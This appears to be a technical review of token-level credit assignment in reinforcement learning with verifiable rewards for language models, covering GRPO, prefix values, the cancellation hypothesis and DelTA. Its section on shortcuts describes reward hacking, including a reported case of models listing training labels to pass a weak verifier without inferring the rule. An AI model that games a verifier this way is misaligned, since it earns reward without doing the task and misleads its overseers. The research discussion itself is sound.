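# Concentrating training signal on decisive tokens: effects on generalization and reward hacking

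## What is a decisive token, and why does an outcome reward not point to it?

A decisive token is a token in a language model's output whose choice greatly changes the probability of the rewarded outcome. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, such as short words, pieces of longer words, digits, and punctuation marks. A solution to a mathematics problem can contain thousands of tokens, and most don't affect whether the final answer is correct. A few do, such as those where the model chooses a method or drops a minus sign. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training models to reason, mostly gives one score for the whole solution, and that score doesn't identify the decisive tokens.

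Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions earned a reward. A survey by Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Many methods in this literature try to find the tokens that matter and train mainly on those. It is less clear whether this makes a model better at the task or only better at getting a higher score.

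### How one update works

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state $s_t$, the next token is the action $a_t$, and the model is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters.

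Policy-gradient training samples a response, scores it, and adjusts the parameters. For each token in the response there is a direction in parameter space that would make this token more probable after this particular prefix. The update multiplies each direction by a number and adds up the results:

$$u = \sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the number $c_t$ the token's credit in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. Positive credit makes the token more likely after the same prefix, negative credit makes it less likely, and zero credit drops the token from the update. The methods in this field differ mainly in how they set $c_t$.

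### RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score a model's answers, for instance by matching the final answer against a known solution. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models. Earlier practice scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used a verifier that compared mathematical answers with the reference and ran the model's programs against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to exploitation in large training runs.

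The algorithm behind that result is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network, the critic, to predict how well a partial response will turn out. GRPO does without the critic and compares responses with each other. For one prompt it samples $G$ responses, obtains their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives response $i$ the advantage

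$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ then gets $A_i$ as its credit. (The full objective also averages over the response's tokens, limits how far one update can move the model, and penalizes drift from a reference model.)

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and every token in a wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight responses' advantages sum to zero. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, each advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

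Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from the general theory of policy gradients and prove that it must give every token in a response the same credit. No reward arrives before the end of the response, so the reward still to come is the same at every position, and so is the group average that GRPO subtracts from it. GRPO can therefore rank responses but not the tokens within them. *GRAIL* (2026) points out that a filler word, or a faulty derivation that happens to precede a correct answer, receives the same credit as the reasoning that produced the answer.

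### Prefix value and exact token advantage

Finer credit needs a quantity that changes from token to token. The natural one is the prefix value: the probability that the model, continuing from a given partial response, ends with a reward of 1. Before the first token it equals the model's success rate on the prompt. After the last token it equals the reward itself, 0 or 1. Write $V_t$ for the value after $t$ tokens. The exact token advantage is the change that one token brings:

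$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

A decisive token is one for which this change is large, in either direction. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the changes along a response always add up to $R - V_0$, the final reward minus the initial success rate. These two values determine the total credit, but not how to divide it among the tokens.

In this invented example, the model solves a problem half the time, and one of its failed solutions is shortened to four tokens. The prefix value starts at 0.50 and is 0.50, 0.85, 0.10 and 0 after each successive token. The last column is based on a group of eight responses, four of them correct, which gives each failure a GRPO advantage of −1.

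| Token | Value before | Value after | Exact advantage | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Choice of a good method | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 | −1 |
| Sign error | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Wrong final answer | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −1 |

The exact advantages sum to −0.50, as they must, and identify one good choice and one slip. GRPO penalizes the good choice as strongly as the slip, and it also penalizes the filler word.

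In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) split solutions to competition-level problems into reasoning steps and estimated the value at each step by having the model continue from there several times. Most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. In one response they print, a single step was critical, and after it the model always reached the right answer. Each step is many tokens long, so the results show that decisive places are rare, but not that they are single tokens.

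### Uniform credit is right on average

From the table one might conclude that GRPO trains the model towards the wrong thing. Averaged over many samples, it mostly does not. For the plain policy gradient the following identity holds:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Replacing the outcome $R$ with the exact token advantage, $V_t - V_{t-1}$, leaves the expected update unchanged. For a fixed prefix and next token, the average outcome over all continuations is by definition $V_t$, the prefix value after that token, so $V_t can replace $R$. Subtracting $V_{t-1}$ doesn't change the expected update either. $V_{t-1}$ is the same for every token the model might have written next, and because the probabilities of those tokens always sum to 1, its contribution averages to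 zero.

To illustrate the identity with the invented solution, we can give each token the outcome minus 0.50, the success rate on the prompt. The good choice of method leads to success 85% of the time, so it receives +0.50 in 85% of cases and −0.50 in the other 15%. The average is +0.35, which is its exact advantage. The sign error leads to success 10% of the time, so it receives −0.40 on average, while its exact advantage is −0.75. The −0.35 difference would be the same for every alternative at that point, so it has no effect on the expected update.

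The two differ in noise. The filler word receives +0.50 or −0.50 with equal probability and averages zero, so everything it adds to a single update is noise, and a long response contains thousands of tokens like it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a paper on simulated walking robots, note that the exact advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. But the advantage has to be estimated, and they consider a biased estimate more dangerous than a noisy one. More samples reduce noise, but bias can lead training to a poor solution however many samples there are.

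So a method with exact token advantages would have the same expected update as uniform credit, with less variance. Scaling credit by a proxy for importance that is easier to compute generally changes the expected update, and therefore what the model learns. Nearly all practical methods use a proxy or a rough estimate. GRPO itself departs somewhat from the identity because it divides by the group's standard deviation and by response length, and clips large changes.

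### How long the responses are

The noise grows with response length. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* allowed 32,768, then 65,536 for the last part of its first training run. By Zhang's figures, a school-level word problem takes about 500 tokens and hard competition mathematics takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agent tasks, where a model calls tools or edits software over many turns, routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000. One software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If 20 tokens out of 20,000 decide the result, uniform credit puts 0.1% of its weight on them. Zhang regards uniform credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter responses but becomes steadily less informative in agent tasks. There, one wrong tool call at the third turn can lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it.

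### Four families of methods

The crudest remedy is a token mask, which removes some tokens from the training loss. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train only on the 20% of tokens at which the model is most uncertain about what comes next. They reason that most tokens merely complete a phrase, while words like "however" or "suppose" determine which line of thought follows. But uncertainty is an imperfect measure of how decisive a token is, because a model can be uncertain between two synonyms or fully confident in a token that ruins the answer.

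Advantage shaping keeps every token in the loss but varies the weights. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the weights depend on the model's uncertainty and are normalized so that their mean equals the ordinary GRPO advantage. Uncertain tokens get more of the credit when a response has a positive advantage, and confident tokens get more of the penalty when it is negative. *GRAIL* instead weights each token by an estimate of how sensitive the final answer is to it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that credit whole segments of a response rather than individual tokens.

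Dense rewards add scores partway through the response. These scores can come from a process reward model, which is a network trained to judge intermediate steps, or from sampling continuations, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, the credit becomes $A_i + w_t$, where $w_t$ is positive for steps that seem to raise the chance of success and negative for steps that seem to lower it. Sampling takes a lot of compute. In their experiments, the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens.

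Token-weighted preference losses modify a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Basic DPO treats each response as a single action. The weighted versions try to locate the tokens that made one response better than the other.

### Shortcuts, narrowing, robustness

Reward hacking means earning high measured reward in a way the designers did not intend. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make this precise for verifiable rewards in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A verifier sometimes accepts an incorrect response, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. The training objective counts only acceptances, so an incorrect response that is accepted earns the same credit as a correct one. Reward hacking is evident when the reward rises while actual correctness falls.

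A shortcut is a strategy that earns reward in training without the ability the reward was meant to measure. The term is older than RLVR. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A shortcut can produce correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of reward hacking. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled trains, for example that a train with a red car goes east. Models trained with RLVR, including OpenAI's GPT-5, sometimes listed each train's label instead, and a verifier that checked only those labels accepted the list. To test whether the verifier caused this, the researchers trained two copies of one base model with different verifiers. Only the copy trained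 with the verifier that checked only labels learned the shortcut. The other verifier renamed the trains before checking the answer, so that a memorized list would fail.

As this case shows, a token can be decisive without helping the response to be correct, because prefix value measures only the chance of acceptance. The token at which a response stops looking for a rule and starts listing labels may raise that chance sharply, and a method that locates decisive tokens perfectly would then give that token extra credit. By the identity above, uniform credit also reinforces it on average, but with more noise. Experiments are needed to determine whether sharper credit speeds up the learning of shortcuts in practice.

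Narrowing is the second possible effect, and the usual instrument for it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n \geq k$ samples for each problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over all problems. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Consider a model that solves each of two problems 40% of the time: its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@100 is practically 100%. If training leaves it solving the first problem always and the second never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@100 falls to 50%. Concentrated credit acts hardest on the points where a response could have gone another way, which is a reason to suspect it of closing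 off alternatives.

A third, more hopeful possibility is that withholding credit from filler and coincidental tokens may leave a model with fewer irrelevant patterns and so make it more robust on new tasks. Mishra and colleagues suggest that uniform credit teaches whole solution templates, which a model can repeat but struggles to recombine. This is a conjecture, because they measured gradients and training accuracy, not performance on unfamiliar problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues offer firmer evidence. When they replaced PPO's critic with values estimated from sampled continuations, the models reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy on school-level and competition mathematics.

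## How much does uniform credit already sort decisive tokens from the rest?

GRPO gives every token of a response the same credit, but training leaves the model's next-token predictions almost unchanged at most positions. The model's higher accuracy depends on a minority of positions where the predictions differ. Uniform credit therefore sorts decisive tokens from the rest to some extent, even without a method that looks for them. Researchers disagree about how well it does this.

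### Most predictions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RLVR. One used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with fairly tight limits on how far the model can move. The other used DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Each trained model wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, and the researchers compared its next-token distribution with the base model's at every position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions with no token in common.

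The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The measure misses some changes because it covered only the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, so a token that fell from 99% to 75% counts as unchanged. But the pattern also held with the full distributions. *Not only where, But when* (2026), a paper on scheduling credit over a training run, lists several other studies that found the same unevenness.

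The changes were largest at the start of a response, where the model settles on an approach, and rose slightly again near the final answer. A list of words could not pick out these positions, because "the" is among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, yet almost nothing changed at most of its occurrences. The base model's uncertainty does not reliably identify them either, since DAPO also overturned predictions the base model had been confident in.

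Where training changed a prediction, it mostly moved probability between tokens that the base model already favoured. At these positions, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices had a base probability below 1%, though Meng and colleagues caution that these rare choices may still matter for accuracy.

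Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions token by token, changed predictions more broadly than RLVR did. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, predictions shifted throughout the response, and more of the new top-ranked tokens came from far down the base model's ranking. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the fine-tuned model was trained on another model's text, while the RLVR models were trained on their own samples, which already had fairly high probability. That difference may account for some of the sparsity under RLVR.

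### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether these differences affected the answer, Meng and colleagues had one model write the solution and let the other choose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a small threshold. They capped the number of interventions, after which the first model finished alone. The two models often chose the same token anyway, so the counts below include only swaps that changed the text.

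| Competition | Training | Direction of the swap | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | trained into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base into trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | trained into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
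| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | trained into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base into trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | trained into base | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base into trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | below 4.5% |

Swapping in 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model was enough to give the base model the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024, and swapping 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's output was enough to erase the gain. Swaps at random positions hardly helped. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, which means that the improvement is spread over dozens or hundreds of positions rather than one or two. The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable in context but still led to wrong solutions. Fewer swaps might be enough, because some of the disagreements between the models presumably make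 no difference.

Meng and colleagues tried giving more credit to the few positions that may carry the gain. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they scaled each token's advantage according to how much its probability had just changed. Extra weight on the most-changed tokens raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%, over three runs. Extra weight on the least-changed tokens raised it to 44.9%. Since opposite weightings helped about equally, better targeting of decisive tokens is unlikely to explain the improvement.

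### Why equal credit produces unequal updates

A token's probability depends on its own credit and the credit of other tokens in the batch. The simplest case is a shared beginning. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct, so that each token gets a credit of +1 or −1. Four of the eight open with the same step, and three of those are correct. Each token in that step then occurs four times in the same context, with three credits of +1 and one of −1, which average +0.5. If all eight responses shared the opening, the credits for each of its tokens would sum to zero. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) makes the general point that GRPO in effect scores each shared prefix by the mean reward of the responses that begin with it. This mean is a rough estimate of the prefix's value, and the paper finds that shared prefixes are very common in practice.

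After the responses diverge, no two contexts are identical, but the tokens still share the model's parameters. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to the one their response's reward would suggest, losing probability in correct responses or gaining it in wrong ones. Correct and wrong responses had almost the same proportions of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were of similar size. The effect shrank greatly when the researchers left wrong responses out of the update, so it must come from interactions between the two kinds of response.

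A short derivation shows where these interactions enter. Number all tokens in the batch from 1 to $N$. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of token $k$'s log-probability and $A_k$ the advantage of the response it belongs to. One update with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by

$$\theta' - \theta = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_k A_k \, g_k$$

For a small step, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is the inner product of $g_j$ with this movement:

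$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \Big( A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle \Big)$$

The first term is the effect of the token's own credit and always has the sign of $A_j$. The sum is the coupling term, to which every other token contributes in proportion to how closely its gradient aligns with this token's. Together, thousands of these contributions can outweigh the token's own credit.

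To see which tokens interact, Cheng and colleagues approximate the gradient by its part in the output layer. This is the matrix that turns the model's internal state at a position, the vector $h_j$, into a score for each token of the vocabulary. There the gradient is $r_j h_j^\top$. The vector $r_j$ has a 1 in the place of the token actually written, minus the probabilities $\pi_j$ that the model had assigned to all tokens. The inner product then splits into two factors:

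$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k \rangle \cdot \langle r_j, r_k \rangle$$

The first factor measures how similar the two contexts are, and it is positive for most pairs. If the same token $o$ stands at both positions, the second factor is roughly

$$\langle r_j, r_k \rangle \approx \big(1 - \pi_j(o)\big)\big(1 - \pi_k(o)\big)$$

The approximation leaves out a non-negative term for probability that both positions give to the same other tokens. The factor is 0.49 when the probability is 30% at both positions, and 0.0001 when it is 99%. A confident prediction leaves almost nothing to correct, so its gradient is close to zero, and the token has little effect on other tokens and is little affected by them. This also helps explain why training leaves so many predictions unchanged.

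For two different tokens, the second factor is $-\pi_j(o_k) - \pi_k(o_j) + \langle \pi_j, \pi_k \rangle$. It is usually close to zero, because a token written at one position is rarely likely at another. The exception is a pair of similar forks. If the model gives "so" and "but" 50% each at both positions, the factor for "so" at one and "but" at the other is −0.5. If "so" led to a correct answer and "but" to a wrong one, the two updates reinforce each other.

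The cancellation hypothesis follows from the same-token case. An uncertain "therefore" in a correct response raises the probability of every similar "therefore" in the batch, and one in a wrong response lowers it. If the word is equally common in both, the effects offset each other. A token that is more typical of correct responses keeps a surplus. For any direction $u$ in parameter space, let $m_{i,u}$ be how strongly response $i$ pushes along it. What survives is

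$$S_u = \sum_i A_i \, (m_{i,u} - \bar m_u)$$

where $\bar m_u$ is the group's average. This is, up to scale, the covariance between a response's advantage and the presence of the pattern.

### How well the hypothesis holds up

Cheng and colleagues tested the coupling by removing selected tokens from the loss and repeating the same update. Randomly chosen tokens had raised a given token's probability in about 50% of cases, the rate expected by chance. For occurrences of the same token that the model had predicted with low confidence, the figure was about 75%. The effect was weaker for tokens that were only identical or only low-confidence. They ran this test with plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps little more than the sign of each parameter's gradient. The output-layer approximation is also loose, because updating that layer alone moves only about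 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update.

The surviving tokens are not necessarily the decisive ones. For each token in a sample, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 continuations from just before the token and 256 from just after it, and used the difference in success rate to estimate the token's value. Tokens that GRPO had boosted were worth more on average than tokens it had suppressed, in both correct and wrong responses. The gap was widest among the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy, and it grew with the number of responses in the batch. It appears to be small, though, since they plot it in thousandths. Uniform credit shifts the update towards better tokens but is far from separating them cleanly from the rest.

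They also compared a normal GRPO update with an update on only the correct responses, using the same batch and checkpoint. The correct-only update mostly boosted symbols, determiners and other template material, while the normal update shifted the emphasis to nouns, verbs and reasoning conjunctions. Training can still work without wrong responses, because filler tokens average out in the plain policy gradient even if only correct responses count. Including wrong responses helps cancel the filler within one batch instead of over many. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) trains only on responses with a positive advantage and shows that, with binary rewards, the update still follows the direction of the policy gradient. Its method outperformed earlier ones that train only on successes.

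If cancellation matters, then the way a batch is put together should matter too. Training software commonly splits the sampled responses at random into smaller batches and updates the model after each, so that correct and wrong answers to the same prompt end up in different updates. Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. Query-preserved mini-batching keeps all responses to a prompt in one update, and reward-balanced batching postpones the update until both correct and wrong responses are well represented. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

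| Model | Ordinary batches | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

In the opposite experiment, putting correct and wrong responses into separate updates lowered performance substantially. The table overstates the effect for the 7B model, whose ordinary training run collapsed. Reward balancing also discards some responses, so part of its benefit may come from the choice of data. Query-preserved batching is the cleaner test because it changes only which responses the model learns from together. Its gains range from 1.1 to 4.5 points.

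### DelTA: shared patterns drown out the signal

Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *DelTA*, start from the same first-order expansion and arrive at a less favourable view of uniform credit. They split the update into two sides:

$$\theta' - \theta \;\propto\; M_+ \mu_+ - M_- \mu_-$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the advantage-weighted average of the token gradients in responses with positive advantage, and $M_+$ is the sum of those advantages over all tokens. $\mu_-$ and $M_-$ are defined the same way for responses with negative advantage, using the advantages' absolute values. A token gains probability if its gradient matches $\mu_+$ better than $\mu_-$, after accounting for $M_+$ and $M_-$. Correct and wrong solutions share many patterns, such as formatting and names from the problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, these frequent patterns dominate both averages and dilute the rarer directions that distinguish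 positive responses from negative ones.

DelTA therefore gives more weight to tokens that are typical of their own side only. For a token with gradient $v$ in a positive-advantage response, the score is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert v - \mu_- \rVert^2 - \lVert v - \mu_+ \rVert^2}{\gamma_+}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma_+$ adapts to how widely the differences spread. For negative-advantage responses the two averages trade places. The method then recomputes the averages with these scores as weights, scores every token again, and maps the result to a weight between 0.8 and 1.2. To keep the cost down it calculates the scores from an output-layer stand-in for the gradient, $(1 - p)\,h$, with $p$ the token's probability. The extra work took about 10% of the first training step.

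| Evaluation | DAPO | DelTA |
|---|---|---|
| Seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base | 22.95 | 28.40 |
| Seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-14B-Base | 35.09 | 39.91 |
| Seven mathematics benchmarks, Olmo3-7B-Base | 19.01 | 22.80 |
| Code generation, three benchmarks | 47.7 | 49.5 |
| Science and general knowledge, Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.87 | 62.38 |
| Science and general knowledge, Qwen3-14B-Base | 66.77 | 68.40 |

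On mathematics with the two Qwen models, the best competing methods scored 25.14 and 37.29, about 3 points below DelTA. On four of the benchmarks, DelTA scored 23.27 and DAPO 19.05, while random weights from the same range as DelTA's scored 18.34, so the gain does not come from merely disturbing the weights. Comparison with the other side is also essential, since a variant that favoured tokens close to their own side's average and ignored the other side scored 17.94.

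Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, so their significance test covers only the randomness of sampling answers from it. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the seven benchmarks. Meng and colleagues report a spread of 1.35 points across three DAPO runs on a 7B model, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. DelTA's lead over DAPO in mathematics is well above that spread, but its gain in code generation is not much larger than it.

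### Where the two accounts agree

Cheng and colleagues hold that shared patterns cancel, and Zhang and colleagues that they dominate. The two statements concern different quantities. Let $b$ be what the two averages have in common, so that $\mu_+ = b + d_+$ and $\mu_- = b + d_-$. The update is then proportional to

$$(M_+ - M_-)\, b + M_+ d_+ - M_- d_-$$

If the two sides have equal weight, $b$ disappears from the update, however large it is in each average. A GRPO group's advantages sum to zero, so the sides balance whenever its responses are equally long. They also balance if the loss first averages over the tokens within each response, as in the original GRPO. DAPO counts every token equally, which gives long responses more weight. Suppose four correct responses have 4,000 tokens each, four wrong ones have 6,000 each, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Then $M_+$ is 16,000 and $M_-$ is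 24,000, and the difference, a fifth of the total weight, makes shared patterns less likely.

*EviRover* (2026), a paper on agents that inspect images, derives the same imbalance whenever length correlates with advantage. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed it when they trained with one response per prompt and subtracted the average reward of the whole batch. When every token counted equally, long failures outweighed the successes, and responses grew until 45.3% of them reached the length limit. Averaging within each response kept training stable. Hu and colleagues expect ordinary groups to balance by themselves as long as responses to the same prompt have similar lengths.

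Both sets of experiments counted tokens as DAPO does, so the choice of loss cannot explain the disagreement. But Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response, while Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 20,480. The higher limit leaves more room for response lengths to differ, and therefore for cancellation to be incomplete. This could explain the disagreement, but it has not been measured.

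Noise is another reason both can be right. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes tokens such as "=" and "Answer:" that occur about equally often in correct and wrong solutions and that, like other filler, add mostly noise to a single update. Giving these tokens less weight would reduce that noise even where their effects cancel over a long run.

In DelTA, training on the 50% of tokens with the highest weights beat training on all of them, a random half performed about as well as the full set, and training on the lowest-weighted half collapsed. This is not clear evidence that shared tokens such as formatting do active harm, because the lowest-weighted half contains the tokens in correct responses whose gradients look most like those of wrong responses, and vice versa. Training on these alone probably pushes the model against the direction of the full update, which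 would explain the collapse. The lowest average weights in the published word cloud also belong to words like "Seat", "players" and "Hamilton", which come from the content of particular problems and have little to do with formatting.

DelTA thus depends on the sorting that uniform credit already does. It takes the contrast between the two sides from the ordinary update and sharpens it somewhat, with no token weighing more than 1.5 times as much as another. Widening the range of token weights to 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the score from 23.27 to 23.07, and a second or third round of refinement lowered it to about 22.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect that additional rounds overfit the batch. Running DelTA with query-preserved batches and a loss that averages within each response would help separate the two accounts. If most of its advantage over uniform credit disappeared, incomplete cancellation would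 be the likely source of the gain.

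## How can decisive tokens be identified?

To sort tokens deliberately, a training method needs an importance signal, which is a measurable proxy for how decisive a token is. The most direct signal is how often the model succeeds when it is run repeatedly from the same prefix. Other signals require less compute, only a few passes over a finished response, but they measure something other than the token's effect on the outcome.

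### Sampling continuations

Prefix value is a probability, so counting successes gives an estimate of it. Kazemnejad and colleagues have the model finish a response $K$ times from the same prefix and average the rewards:

$$\hat V_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

This is Monte Carlo value estimation. The difference $\hat V_t - \hat V_{t-1}$ estimates the exact token advantage without bias, however small $K$ is, but it can be very noisy. Each continuation succeeds with probability $V_t$, so the estimate has variance $V_t(1-V_t)/K$, which is highest when success and failure are equally likely. For the difference between two independent estimates, the variances add up. At a prefix value near 0.5, the standard errors are:

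| Continuations per prefix | Error of one prefix value | Error of a token's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues train with nine continuations, which is too few to detect the effect of a token that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Distinguishing a change of five percentage points from zero at two standard errors takes about 800 continuations on each side of the token. Cheng and colleagues used 256 on each side, so the differences of a few thousandths that they plotted are detectable only when averaged over many tokens.

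The estimates are much more accurate where the outcome is nearly certain. Kazemnejad and colleagues took the average of 256 continuations as the true value and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. Estimates from nine continuations were correct for 70–90% of the prefixes, while PPO's critic started low and climbed to 65%. An average of nine pass-or-fail results is always a multiple of 1/9, and none of these multiples is within 0.05 of 0.5, so most of the correct estimates must come from prefixes where success was almost certain or almost impossible. The critic was even worse at ranking steps, and for most of training it was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same point.

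The number of tokens generated for sampling grows with the square of the response length. Sampling nine continuations after every token of a 1,000-token response, each 500 tokens long on average, requires generating 4.5 million tokens. A 10,000-token response requires 450 million. This is why Kazemnejad and colleagues assign credit to whole reasoning steps rather than individual tokens.

Another way to save compute is to test only promising positions. The algorithm in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) takes the positions where the model was most uncertain, swaps in likely alternatives, and counts how many continuations end in a different answer. Pivotal token search, which produces data for preference training, also compares continuations to find tokens. In a task that involved judging whether two figures from company reports mean the same thing, one response had three decisive choices,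 including "2024" over "2023" and "different" over "consistent". The test rejects positions like "company" versus "company's", where the model is uncertain but both wordings lead to the same answer. However, the algorithm misses decisive tokens that the model wrote with confidence. It also doesn't measure how often continuations end in a different answer when the original token is kept, and on a hard problem many would.

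### Compared with which alternative?

Zhang defines credit as a contrast between the token the model chose and a declared alternative:

$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a')\big], \qquad a' \sim q$$

$R(a)$ is the reward when the model continues after its chosen token $a$. $R(a')$ is the reward when it continues from the same state after an alternative $a'$, drawn from a distribution $q$ that the experimenter must specify. The model, the verifier and the length limit must be the same for both continuations.

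The contrast depends heavily on the choice of $q$. If $q$ is the model's own next-token distribution, the alternatives have an average value of $V_{t-1}$, and the contrast equals the exact token advantage. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) instead compares the chosen token with the most probable other token. Suppose that at some point the model writes a minus sign 99% of the time and then always fails, and writes a plus sign 1% of the time and then always succeeds. The prefix value before the sign is 0.01, so the minus sign has an exact advantage of only −0.01, because the model was already almost sure to fail. Its credit relative to the plus sign is −1, because the plus sign would have led to success.

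Zhang also proves that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the contrast if the experimenter restores the same state before each of the two tokens and keeps the conditions after them equal. Estimating the contrast from recorded responses, without such reruns, requires the stronger assumptions that the model sometimes produced each token in that state and that no hidden factor influenced both the choice of token and the outcome.

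Without these assumptions, even the sign of credit can be impossible to determine. In Zhang's example, the text before the action is always the same, but a hidden coin toss selects action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. Every recorded attempt succeeds. If action 1 always works and action 0 works only on tails, then always taking action 1 would succeed every time and always taking action 0 would succeed half the time, a contrast of +1/2. If instead action 0 always works and action 1 works only on heads, the contrast is −1/2. Both cases produce the same records, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

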